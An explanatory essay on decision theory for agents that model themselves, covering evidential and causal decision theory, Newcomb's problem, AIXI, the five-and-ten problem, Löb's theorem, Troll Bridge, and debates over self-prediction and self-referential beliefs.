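# Time and self-reference in the decisions of agents that model themselves

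## What standard models of choice assume

Decision theory is the formal study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choice. The agent needs a set of acts to choose from, beliefs about the world, and preferences over outcomes. The standard models also assume that the agent looks at the world, picks an act and thereby changes the world, while its own reasoning forms no part of the world it reasons about. This assumption is accurate enough for a gambler at a roulette wheel, but it poorly describes an agent that can predict its own behaviour, or whose behaviour others can predict. Philosophers and computer scientists have collected many problems in which models built on this assumption go wrong.

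### Choice as maximisation

The central quantity is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome's probability as its weight:

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(o_j \text{ if } a)\; U(o_j)$$

The probabilities of outcomes have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is not worth doing because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. Suppose passing has a utility of 100 for him, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.9. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.4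 × 100 = 40.

An agent that follows the theory computes such a number for every act and performs the act with the highest. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong for agents that are part of their own environment, write the rule as

$$\underset{a \in \text{Actions}}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; f(a)$$

where "arg max" means the input at which the function *f* takes its largest value. The notation looks harmless. It does presuppose that such a function exists: that for every act, including all the acts the agent will not perform, there is a definite answer to the question of what would come of it.

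### Causal graphs and two readings of "if"

The expected utility formula doesn't specify what "the probability of the outcome *if* the agent acts" means, and there are two serious candidates. A classic example that distinguishes them is an imaginary world where a certain lesion both gives people a taste for smoking and causes cancer. Smokers there get cancer more often than non-smokers, even though smoking is harmless.

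A causal graph makes the structure visible. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no cycles, so that no path along the arrows leads back to where it began. Here one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer, and smoking and cancer each have an arrow to the agent's utility. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts an equation behind each variable. In the version where smoking is harmless the equations are:

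$$\begin{aligned}
\text{lesion} &:= f_1(\varepsilon_1)\\
\text{smoking} &:= f_2(\text{lesion}, \varepsilon_2)\\
\text{cancer} &:= f_3(\text{lesion}, \varepsilon_3)\\
\text{utility} &:= f_4(\text{smoking}, \text{cancer}, \varepsilon_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The ε terms stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, and the sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation and replacing the variable with a constant in the other equations. If someone forces an agent to smoke, we delete the second equation. The intervention does not affect the lesion, and since smoking does not appear in the equation for cancer, it does not affect the risk of cancer either. Conditioning on smoking instead keeps all four equations and considers only the cases in which the agent smokes, where the lesion is more common. The computer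 scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this framework, writes *do*(smoking) for the intervention to distinguish it from observing that someone smokes.

Each operation gives a decision rule. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that is best news, by expected value conditional on the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects:

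$$\text{EDT: } \arg\max_a\, E(U \mid A = a) \qquad\quad \text{CDT: } \arg\max_a\, E(U \mid do(A = a))$$

EDT and CDT lead the student to the same choice, because the whole correlation between studying and passing comes from the effect of studying. They differ when an act correlates with something it does not cause. In the imaginary world, an EDT agent avoids smoking because it would be a sign of the lesion, while a CDT agent smokes.

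### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) made the difference famous with a case named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing, or left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all this.

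| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. That figure has to hold for one-boxers and two-boxers separately, as Neal (2026) explains in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. If 99 people in 100 took both boxes, a machine that always predicted "both" would be right 99% of the time with no skill.

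An EDT agent conditions on each act in turn. Given that it takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it takes both, that probability is 0.01, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

A CDT agent treats its act as an intervention. In its causal graph, the agent's predisposition causes both the prediction and the act, and the intervention removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act. The probability *p* that the opaque box is full is therefore the same whichever act the agent considers. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, so the agent takes both without needing to know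 *p*.

The two rules conflict even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The philosopher Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, worked out how accurate it must be. With accuracy *R*, EDT favours one box when *R* × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which means when *R* exceeds 0.5005.

One-boxers point out that agents who reason as they do get rich and that others almost never do. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that the smoking lesion shows why this kind of reward doesn't show which choice is rational. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the smoking lesion numbers that match Newcomb's problem. Smoking is worth $1,000, escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, and the lesion determines who gets cancer in 99% of cases. If the agent treats smoking as a sure sign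 of the lesion, EDT again assigns $990,000 to abstaining and $11,000 to smoking. The agent therefore abstains, giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a condition it already has or lacks.

The smoking lesion case is a weaker objection to EDT than it looks. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who notices its own craving already has the evidence that smoking would supply, so smoking is no further bad news. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject both EDT and CDT in favour of a rule of their own, add that in a population of EDT agents no one would smoke and the correlation would vanish. They also argue that the case differs from Newcomb's problem, because a predictor works from a model of the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not.

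After 57 years there is still no consensus. Neal blames vagueness about how the predictor works, and argues that if it uses ordinary statistical forecasting, which is good but far from perfect, an agent should clearly take both boxes. According to Neal, near-perfect forecasting would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. An agent who cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation then has a causal reason to take one box, since its choice may determine whether the box is filled. That last step rests on a contestable view of consciousness. The more general point, that the payoff table and the accuracy figure do not determine what the choice can affect, does not depend on that view.

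### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A second problem, the prisoner's dilemma, produces the same conflict without a predictor. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the players are psychological twins who know they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

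A CDT agent defects because it cannot influence its twin, and defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An EDT agent that is sure the twin will match it cooperates, because it compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection.

Lewis argued that this is Newcomb's problem with different trappings, or rather two such problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The twin's choice plays the part of the prediction, because the best way to predict someone is to put a replica in the same situation and watch what it does. The replica may be a person or a pattern of bits in a computer. It may also choose before, during or after the agent's own choice. Lewis thought the early prediction in Newcomb's story a dramatic device whose only job is to guarantee that the agent cannot cause it. (He would have defected, and taken both boxes.)

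When the twins are computer programs, it is unclear what an intervention in the causal graph should change. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) considers two agents with identical source code. Intervening on one agent's policy could mean changing the physical result of compiling the code in one machine, which leaves the twin's policy as it was. It could also mean changing how that code compiles in every case, which changes the twin's policy too. Pearl's notion of cause is the physical one, so a CDT agent that uses it defects. The instruction to choose the act with the best effects does not specify which variables an agent can change, so someone has to decide that.

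### AIXI, an agent outside its world

AIXI is the cleanest example of an agent that stands apart from what it acts on. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal learner, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents in a single line. Agent and environment take turns in numbered cycles. In cycle *k* the agent sends out an action, chosen in the light of everything it has perceived so far. The environment then returns an observation and a reward, and cycle *k* + 1 begins. This goes on until a last cycle *m*. The rule for the action is

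$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. AIXI does not know what its environment is, so it considers every program *q* that could be generating what it perceives. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and the last sum is over the programs that would respond to the given actions with exactly the given observations and rewards. Each program has weight 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI learns only by dropping programs that disagree with what has actually happened. The square bracket holds the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima represent looking ahead. AIXI averages over what the environment might return,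 assuming it will take the best action in reply, and so on to the end of its life.

No computer can run AIXI, which Hutter offers as a definition of ideal behaviour. He calls it "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but can never detect that it has settled.

Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic because the model separates it from its environment and links the two only by fixed inputs and outputs. The environment program *q* receives only the agent's actions, so it cannot look inside the agent or damage it. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demo of such agents, treats the loop as a two-player game in which the agent always has its full set of actions, whatever has happened to it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist",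 whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite.

Treating the agent as separate from its environment creates a mathematical problem. AIXI considers only environments that some program can at least approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI itself in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses don't include the true environment, so theorems that assume they do no longer apply. Hutter had already listed what happens when two AIXIs meet among his open questions, and researchers have since devised versions of AIXI that predict themselves.

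Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to contrast standard models of choice with embedded agency. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that she is part of the world she models and tries to improve. She has no controller, and no clean boundary separates her from everything else. She is smaller than the world and her head is part of it, so she cannot hold a full model of it in her head. The world may contain copies of her. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can study and alter herself as she could any other object. Her choice of action is also a fact about the world she is modeling.

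Alexei's way of choosing rests on four assumptions, and Emmy cannot count on any of them.

1. The act is a free input. The maximisation runs over every act, and nothing in the model already settles which one the agent will perform. Emmy may work out what she is going to do before she does it.
2. Beliefs do not affect what they are about. AIXI's environment responds to its actions and never to the weights it gives its hypotheses. Emmy's beliefs are physical states in the world they describe, and other people may read them or react to them.
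3. The agent's preferences among plans agree over time. AIXI in cycle 1 expects its later self to maximise whatever reward then remains, and the later self does so. A CDT agent that hears of Newcomb's predictor a week before the forecast would like to be a one-boxer, and once the boxes are in front of it would rather have both.
4. Observation comes first, then choice, then effect. Every cycle of AIXI keeps to this order. In Newcomb's problem the calendar puts the prediction before the choice, yet what the predictor writes down depends on what the choice will be.

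## When an agent can predict its own action

An agent that can predict its own choice knows which acts it will not take, yet to choose, it needs a value for every possible act. The usual methods of valuing an act then give either no answer or an absurd one.

### Dividing by zero

EDT relies on conditional probabilities, which textbooks define as ratios:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \,\&\, B)}{P(A)}$$

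Let *A* be the proposition that the agent performs some act and *B* the proposition that a certain outcome follows. The probability of *B* given *A* is defined as *P*(*A* and *B*) / *P*(*A*). If the agent is certain that it will not perform the act, *P*(*A*) is 0. *P*(*A* and *B*) cannot exceed *P*(*A*), so it is also 0, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that this trouble is hard to avoid for the ideal reasoner of standard probability theory, which gives probability 1 to every logical truth. Any true statement about what a deterministic program returns is a logical truth, so if the reasoner is such a program and knows its own source code, it knows what it will do.

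One repair is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), prefers this approach on independent grounds. The agent can then have a probability for being paid given that it performs an act it is certain not to perform. This removes the division by zero, but the axioms of probability place almost no constraint on that conditional probability. An agent could be certain that lightning would strike if it reached for the larger of two banknotes, and its probabilities would be consistent as long as it never reached for that note.

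### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by logical proof can arrive at such an absurd belief by valid steps. Suppose it may take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the situation with two short programs, *A* for the agent and *U* for the universe, each of which can refer to the source code of both:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

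A():
    for a fixed time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        [A() = 5 → U() = x] and [A() = 10 → U() = y]
        with x and y each equal to 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    else: return 10
```

An agent chooses between $5 and $10 and receives the amount it chooses. It takes $10 by default and switches to $5 only if it can prove that $5 pays more. If it searches for a proof long enough, it always takes the $5, even though such a proof seems impossible.

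The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that are strong enough for arithmetic and can therefore express statements about their own proofs. Write □*P* for "*P* is provable in the system". Löb's theorem states that if the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P* itself:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

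According to the theorem, a sound system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only when it can also prove *P*. This is surprising because it seems that a sound system should be able to prove the statement for every sentence *P*.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Suppose *L* is provable. Then "if *L* is provable, then *P*" is provable too. The system can also check the proof of *L*, so it can prove that *L* is provable. From these two facts, it can prove *P*. By the theorem's assumption, *P* is true. So if *L* is provable, then *P* is true, which is what *L* states. This argument therefore proves *L*, so *L* is provable and *P* follows.

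(The theorem has other consequences for embedded agents. It lets programs that read each other's code cooperate, and it limits how far a reasoner can trust its later self.)

To apply the theorem to the two programs, let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0":

$$P:\quad [A()=5 \to U()=5]\ \&\ [A()=10 \to U()=0]$$

1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
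3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In formal logic an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so the second half of *P* is also true.
5. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing but the text of the two programs, so the system can prove this conditional.
6. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
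7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it would pay nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a provable but misleading statement about what would follow if the agent took an action that it will not take. More thought does not correct the problem, because the agent has made no logical mistake, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never learns what taking it would pay.

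The result depends on the length of the search. An agent that stops early takes the default $10, so a longer search leads to a worse choice here. The result also depends on an asymmetric design, in which a proof can only move the agent towards the $5. An agent without this asymmetry would look for any proof that assigns a payoff to each act, then take the act with the higher payoff.

For this fairer agent, the order of the search matters. If it tries short proofs first, it quickly finds that taking $5 pays $5 and taking $10 pays $10, and it chooses correctly. But the straightforward proof has to trace what the universe program does, so it gets longer as that program becomes more complicated, while the spurious proof hardly gets longer. If someone replaces *U* with a program that provably returns the same results by a very roundabout route, the spurious proof is the shorter one and the agent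 finds it first.

Step 4 uses the "if … then" of formal logic, which is not what anyone means by wondering "what if I took the $10?" Philosophers usually interpret such a question as being about a possible situation in which the act happens. But if program *A* returns 5, the statement that it returns 10 is false in the way that "7 is even" is false, and there is no possible situation in which it holds. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, discusses conditionals of this sort, such as "if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ". The orthodox theory counts all of them as true, so it implies both that the agent would get $10 if it took the $10 and that it would get nothing.

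CDT's interventions avoid dividing by zero, but here the equation that an intervention would replace is a fact about what a known program computes, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for embedded agents needs an account of such suppositions, and they discuss two attempts, one based on graphs and the other on proof search.

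### Uncertainty and exploration

Real agents are never quite certain what they will do. Even an agent that knows its source code perfectly cannot be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. This uncertainty keeps the probability of every act above zero, so probabilities conditional on each act are defined.

These values can still be absurd. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. Even if the chance of such damage is one in a billion, the probability of damage given that the agent goes right is 1. The agent therefore expects disaster on the right-hand path, however pleasant the path is, and keeps left. Uncertainty doesn't remove the logical problem either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still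 go through the spurious proof for the case in which it does.

A second remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent performs each act at random with some small probability ε, so that over many similar choices it learns what each act leads to. The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore; otherwise it might treat exploratory rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. The agent can keep exploration unpredictable by switching to a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

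Exploration gives the agent accurate information about what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. The interviewer may not foresee a theft that results from rare random exploration, or the employer may forgive it as a one-off, so the applicant learns that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer would notice a settled policy of stealing and reject the applicant. Exploration therefore fails where other parties respond to what the agent is disposed to do, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem.

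A third remedy, the chicken rule, ensures that the agent cannot prove what it will do. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not perform some act, and if it finds one, it performs that act immediately. If the proof system is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, because finding it would make the conclusion false.

The rule blocks the spurious proof at step 2. A proof of *P* no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5, because the agent might also have proved that it won't take the $10, and taken the $10 for that reason. It would then receive $10, and *P* would be false. This could happen only if the system were inconsistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The agent therefore cannot rule this out, and the argument cannot go on to apply Löb's theorem.

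### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has a counterexample of its own. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents a problem that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, the dumb reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent. This logic is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The payoffs are:

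$$U = \begin{cases} +10 & \text{if the agent crosses and PA is consistent}\\ -10 & \text{if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent}\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if the agent does not cross} \end{cases}$$

The agent looks for proofs of the form "this act leads to this payoff" and performs the act with the highest payoff it can prove. This design has the chicken rule built in. If the agent could prove that it would not perform an act, it could also prove, by the logic of step 4 above, that the act leads to the highest payoff, so it would perform the act. Simple spurious proofs therefore don't mislead this agent.

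Let *Q* be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Suppose that *Q* is provable and that the agent crosses. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to something better, such as +10. PA then proves that crossing leads to both −10 and +10, and therefore that the agent doesn't cross. But PA also proves that the agent does cross, because the agent's computation can be carried out in PA. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff really is −10. So if *Q* is provable, *Q* is true. PA can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem PA proves *Q*. The agent finds that crossing leads to −10 and staying leads to 0, so it stays.

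This agent is reasonable not to cross, since it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its logic is consistent. Demski objects instead to its reasoning. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In a second version, the agent uses probabilities and again makes the wrong decision. It crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, stays if its probability of staying is 0, and otherwise maximises expected utility, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first clause. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it should cross. But the same argument applies. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would cross only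 because of the first clause, and then crossing would lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, so it assigns −10 to crossing and stays. It does not weigh the risk, so it would stay even if the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001.

Exploration does not help either, because crossing at random is also a dumb reason, and the troll can punish it. Demski claims, without giving the proof, that the argument also applies to an exploring agent that learns by logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. This agent might cross safely for many rounds, earning +10 each time, until it finds the proof and never chooses to cross again. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and proves nothing, keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge.

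*Troll Bridge* is also a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length can distinguish real counterfactual consequences from spurious ones. Its original form, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, had no troll, only a universe program that returns 10 or 0 for one action, depending on whether PA is consistent, and 5 for any other.

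One could reply that the agent's reasoning is sane. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* said roughly that the agent would cross only if it had proved crossing was a good idea, which would mean that its logic was broken, so it had better not cross. Demski grants that this isn't obviously pathological, but compares it to refusing a chess move because only a madman would play it, before working out where the move leads. The reply has some force for the agent that acts only on proofs, but it fails for the agent that uses probabilities, which could have treated the troll as a small risk and instead became certain of the worst outcome.

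Demski calls the problem "the real smoking lesion". In both cases the agent avoids a beneficial act because the act would be evidence of an internal defect. He still concludes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that EDT has the right counterfactuals, though he concedes that EDT agents do "silly things" at the bridge. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. The chicken rule leaves designers with a dilemma, because removing it brings back spurious proofs, which are far more common than trolls.

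### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

The chicken rule prevents an agent that is still choosing from being certain that it will not perform some act. Several philosophers have thought the rule is unnecessary because deliberating already excludes such certainty. Rabinowicz distinguishes two theses in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). The weak thesis is that an agent does not assign probability 0 or 1 to the options it is choosing among. The strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, is that the agent assigns them no probabilities at all.

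The strong thesis would affect much more than the agent's beliefs about its own acts. Suppose an event *E* is correlated with the agent's doing *A*. The probability of *E* then fixes the probability of *A*:

$$P(A) = \frac{P(E) - P(E \mid \text{not-}A)}{P(E \mid A) - P(E \mid \text{not-}A)}$$

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that gives probability 0.8 to the opaque box being full is committed to a probability of (0.8 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or about 0.81, that it will take one box. An agent that cannot assign a probability to its own choice therefore cannot assign one to the box being full. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) accepts this and concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. Hájek counts such consequences against the thesis. For example, suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and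 one in Iraq, and he believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can have no probability for her worrying until he has decided.

Spohn's main argument for the thesis concerns betting. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction it runs as follows:

1. An agent's probability for a proposition is its betting rate, meaning the ratio of price to prize at which it is equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the proposition. If 90 is a fair price for a bet that pays 200, the rate is 0.45.
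2. If an agent bets on its own act and then performs the act, it gains the prize minus the price.
3. An agent choosing between *A* and *B* therefore accepts a bet on *A* if this gain is large enough to make *A* the better act, and otherwise declines.
4. The gain can change while the ratio of price to prize stays the same.
5. So there is no ratio at which bets on *A* are fair. The agent has no betting rate for *A*, and by the first premise it has no probability for *A*.

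Suppose *B* is worth 4 more than *A*. If a bet on *A* costs 10 and pays 15, the agent gains 5 by accepting it and doing *A*, which is more than the 4 it gives up by not doing *B*. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the ratio of cost to payout is still two-thirds, but the gain is only 2, so the agent declines.

Levi's version instead starts with an agent that prefers *a* to *b* and is offered a bet on *a*. The agent has four options, since it can combine either act with accepting or refusing the bet. Doing *a* and accepting the bet is at least as good as any other combination for every price up to the full prize, so the betting rate for *a* is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will do *a*. Levi holds that an act the agent is certain it won't perform is not an option for it. That leaves *a* as the only option, and the principles of rational choice have nothing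 to rule out. Levi concludes that agents must not assign such probabilities to their options if these principles are ever to rule anything out.

Rabinowicz objects to Spohn's third premise. The agent should accept the bet only if it is sure that it will then do *A*, which means being sure of its own rationality. If it can work out which act is rational, that certainty already violates the weak thesis. Rabinowicz also argues, against Levi, that an agent may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he should not accelerate. Levi answers that the agent in his argument chooses the bet and the act together and is confident that its choice will take effect, so this doubt does not arise.

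That answer is a fair defence of Levi's set-up, but it also shows why the bet is a poor measure of belief. The agent accepts the bet because it can *make* *a* happen, whatever it believed about *a* beforehand. Hájek makes a similar point about identifying probabilities with betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake until 5 a.m. pounding his pillow. Rabinowicz agrees that agents lack betting rates for their current options and concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. Levi says his argument is conditional on identifying the two. He allows that a deliberating agent might have probabilities of some other kind for its acts, though he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon".

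Spohn also argues that these probabilities are useless because the agent will choose whichever act it likes best, however probable that act is. Rabinowicz replies that they can save effort, since an agent has little reason to spend time on an unattractive option that it is very unlikely to choose. Hájek adds that probabilities exist mainly to represent uncertainty, and an agent that is still deliberating is uncertain what it will do. He thinks the agent is usually better placed than any onlooker to judge this, because it can notice its own inclinations. The philosopher James Joyce also rejects the strong thesis, arguing that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency. But he agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

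Liu and Price (2019) defend a qualified version of the thesis in *Heart of DARCness*. They first argue that gaps in an agent's probabilities are ordinary. An airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning, and a detective who is still thinking through new evidence has not yet settled on a new opinion. Deliberation is also an updating process that takes time.

Their second argument is about how people answer questions about their own beliefs. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining answers by considering whether it is raining. Similarly, if a guest-house owner asks a guest whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today, the guest can answer the second question only by answering the first. While he is deciding, he cannot treat his choice as something to forecast from evidence. Liu and Price concede that he may still have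 a record of an earlier forecast, and that whether to call this record a probability is largely a matter of terminology. In an earlier paper (2018), they argue that Joyce accepts essentially the same thesis under another name.

This qualified thesis is a plausible account of making up one's mind, but it does not solve the five-and-ten problem. The agent in that problem considers only the consequences of each act, as Liu and Price think a deliberator should, and never forecasts its choice from past behaviour. The spurious proof misleads it about those consequences. Even if the agent assigned no probabilities to its own acts, it would still need values for the acts it will reject.

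### Whether there are correct counterfactuals

There may be no correct values for the acts an agent doesn't take. A reader of the five-and-ten problem can see that taking the $10 would pay $10, but the reader is outside the problem. Demski and Garrabrant observe that when we say one agent program fails and another would succeed, we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world. We can then put different programs in the agent's place and see what each one earns. The agent can't do this, because it is part of a world in which only one act ever happens. Statements about the other acts might therefore be only inventions of whoever separated the agent from the world.

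Demski and Garrabrant accept that agents may invent their counterfactuals, but deny that this removes the puzzle. Intelligent agents still do something when they make decisions, and the counterfactuals they invent serve them well, but nobody has yet described what they do precisely enough to write it as a program. Demski and Garrabrant study the case because it shows that we don't understand how to evaluate an action even when everything about the world is known and the task is to pick the larger of two sums of money. They are not worried that future machines will work out their own actions and then freeze.

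People rarely have this difficulty. A woman who knows she will take the $10 may be able to imagine taking the $5 only by supposing that she has gone blind. Her counterfactual is as absurd as the formal agent's, but hers is harmless because it is about taking the $5, which she is right to reject, while the agent's is about taking the $10.

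## Beliefs that affect whether they are true

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's belief about the $10 is true only because the agent holds it. Ordinary beliefs can also affect their own truth. Someone who believes she is confident tends to act confidently, and a student who expects to get into a university may study hard enough to get in. Other beliefs make themselves less likely to be true, and in some cases no opinion the agent could hold would be correct.

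### Garrabrant's argument

A Bayesian reasoner represents uncertainty with probabilities and updates them on evidence. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant argued that the usual justifications for reasoning this way do not apply to facts that depend on the agent's beliefs about them.

Garrabrant imagines the world as a causal graph in which the agent is one of the variables. If a path of arrows leads from a variable to the agent, the variable is in the agent's past, and the agent observes it. If a path leads from the agent to a variable, the variable is in the agent's future, and the agent controls it. Everything else is "space-like separated" from the agent, a term from relativity theory for events that cannot influence each other. Past and future here depend on what affects what rather than on the calendar, an idea Garrabrant calls logical time. An ancient event that makes no difference to the agent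 is therefore space-like separated from it.

One standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them could have had more accurate beliefs however the world turned out. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to rain and probability 1 to no rain, which add up to 1.5 instead of 1. We can measure the error of each belief as the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. The agent's total error is 0.25 if it stays dry and 1.25 if it rains. With probabilities of 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for no rain, the totals would be 0.125 and 1.125, which are lower in both cases.

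This comparison assumes that the weather stays the same when the agent changes its beliefs. The corresponding assumption fails for Garrabrant's sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." Call it *S*, and suppose an agent gives 0.5 to *S* and 1 to its negation. Since 0.5 is not less than 1/2, *S* is false, and the total error is 0.25. According to the argument, the agent should switch to 0.25 and 0.75, but then *S* becomes true and the error rises to 1.125. Beliefs that obey the laws of probability always have a total error of at least 0.5 here, so none do as well as the original pair.

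Garrabrant does not conclude that agents should give up on probabilities for everything they can affect. A walker can affect whether she gets wet by taking an umbrella, but she doesn't control whether it rains, so she still needs ordinary probabilities for the rain.

The most forceful critic among the commenters cited a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. It derives the laws of probability, given some assumptions, as the only way to extend propositional logic to degrees of certainty, and it does not involve time. The best reply is that the theorem starts from a fixed set of premises, while the truth of *S* depends on the probability the agent ends up assigning to *S*. If the agent knows its own probabilities exactly, it cannot consistently assign any probability to *S*. If it assigns less than 1/2, it can deduce that *S* is true, so it should assign 1. If it assigns 1/2 or more, it can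 deduce that *S* is false, so it should assign 0.

The critic also said that Bayesians can handle such cases by including the agent in the model. This works for an onlooker, who can find out what the agent believes and then calculate whether *S* is true. But the agent has to find a belief that agrees with the model, and there may be none or several.

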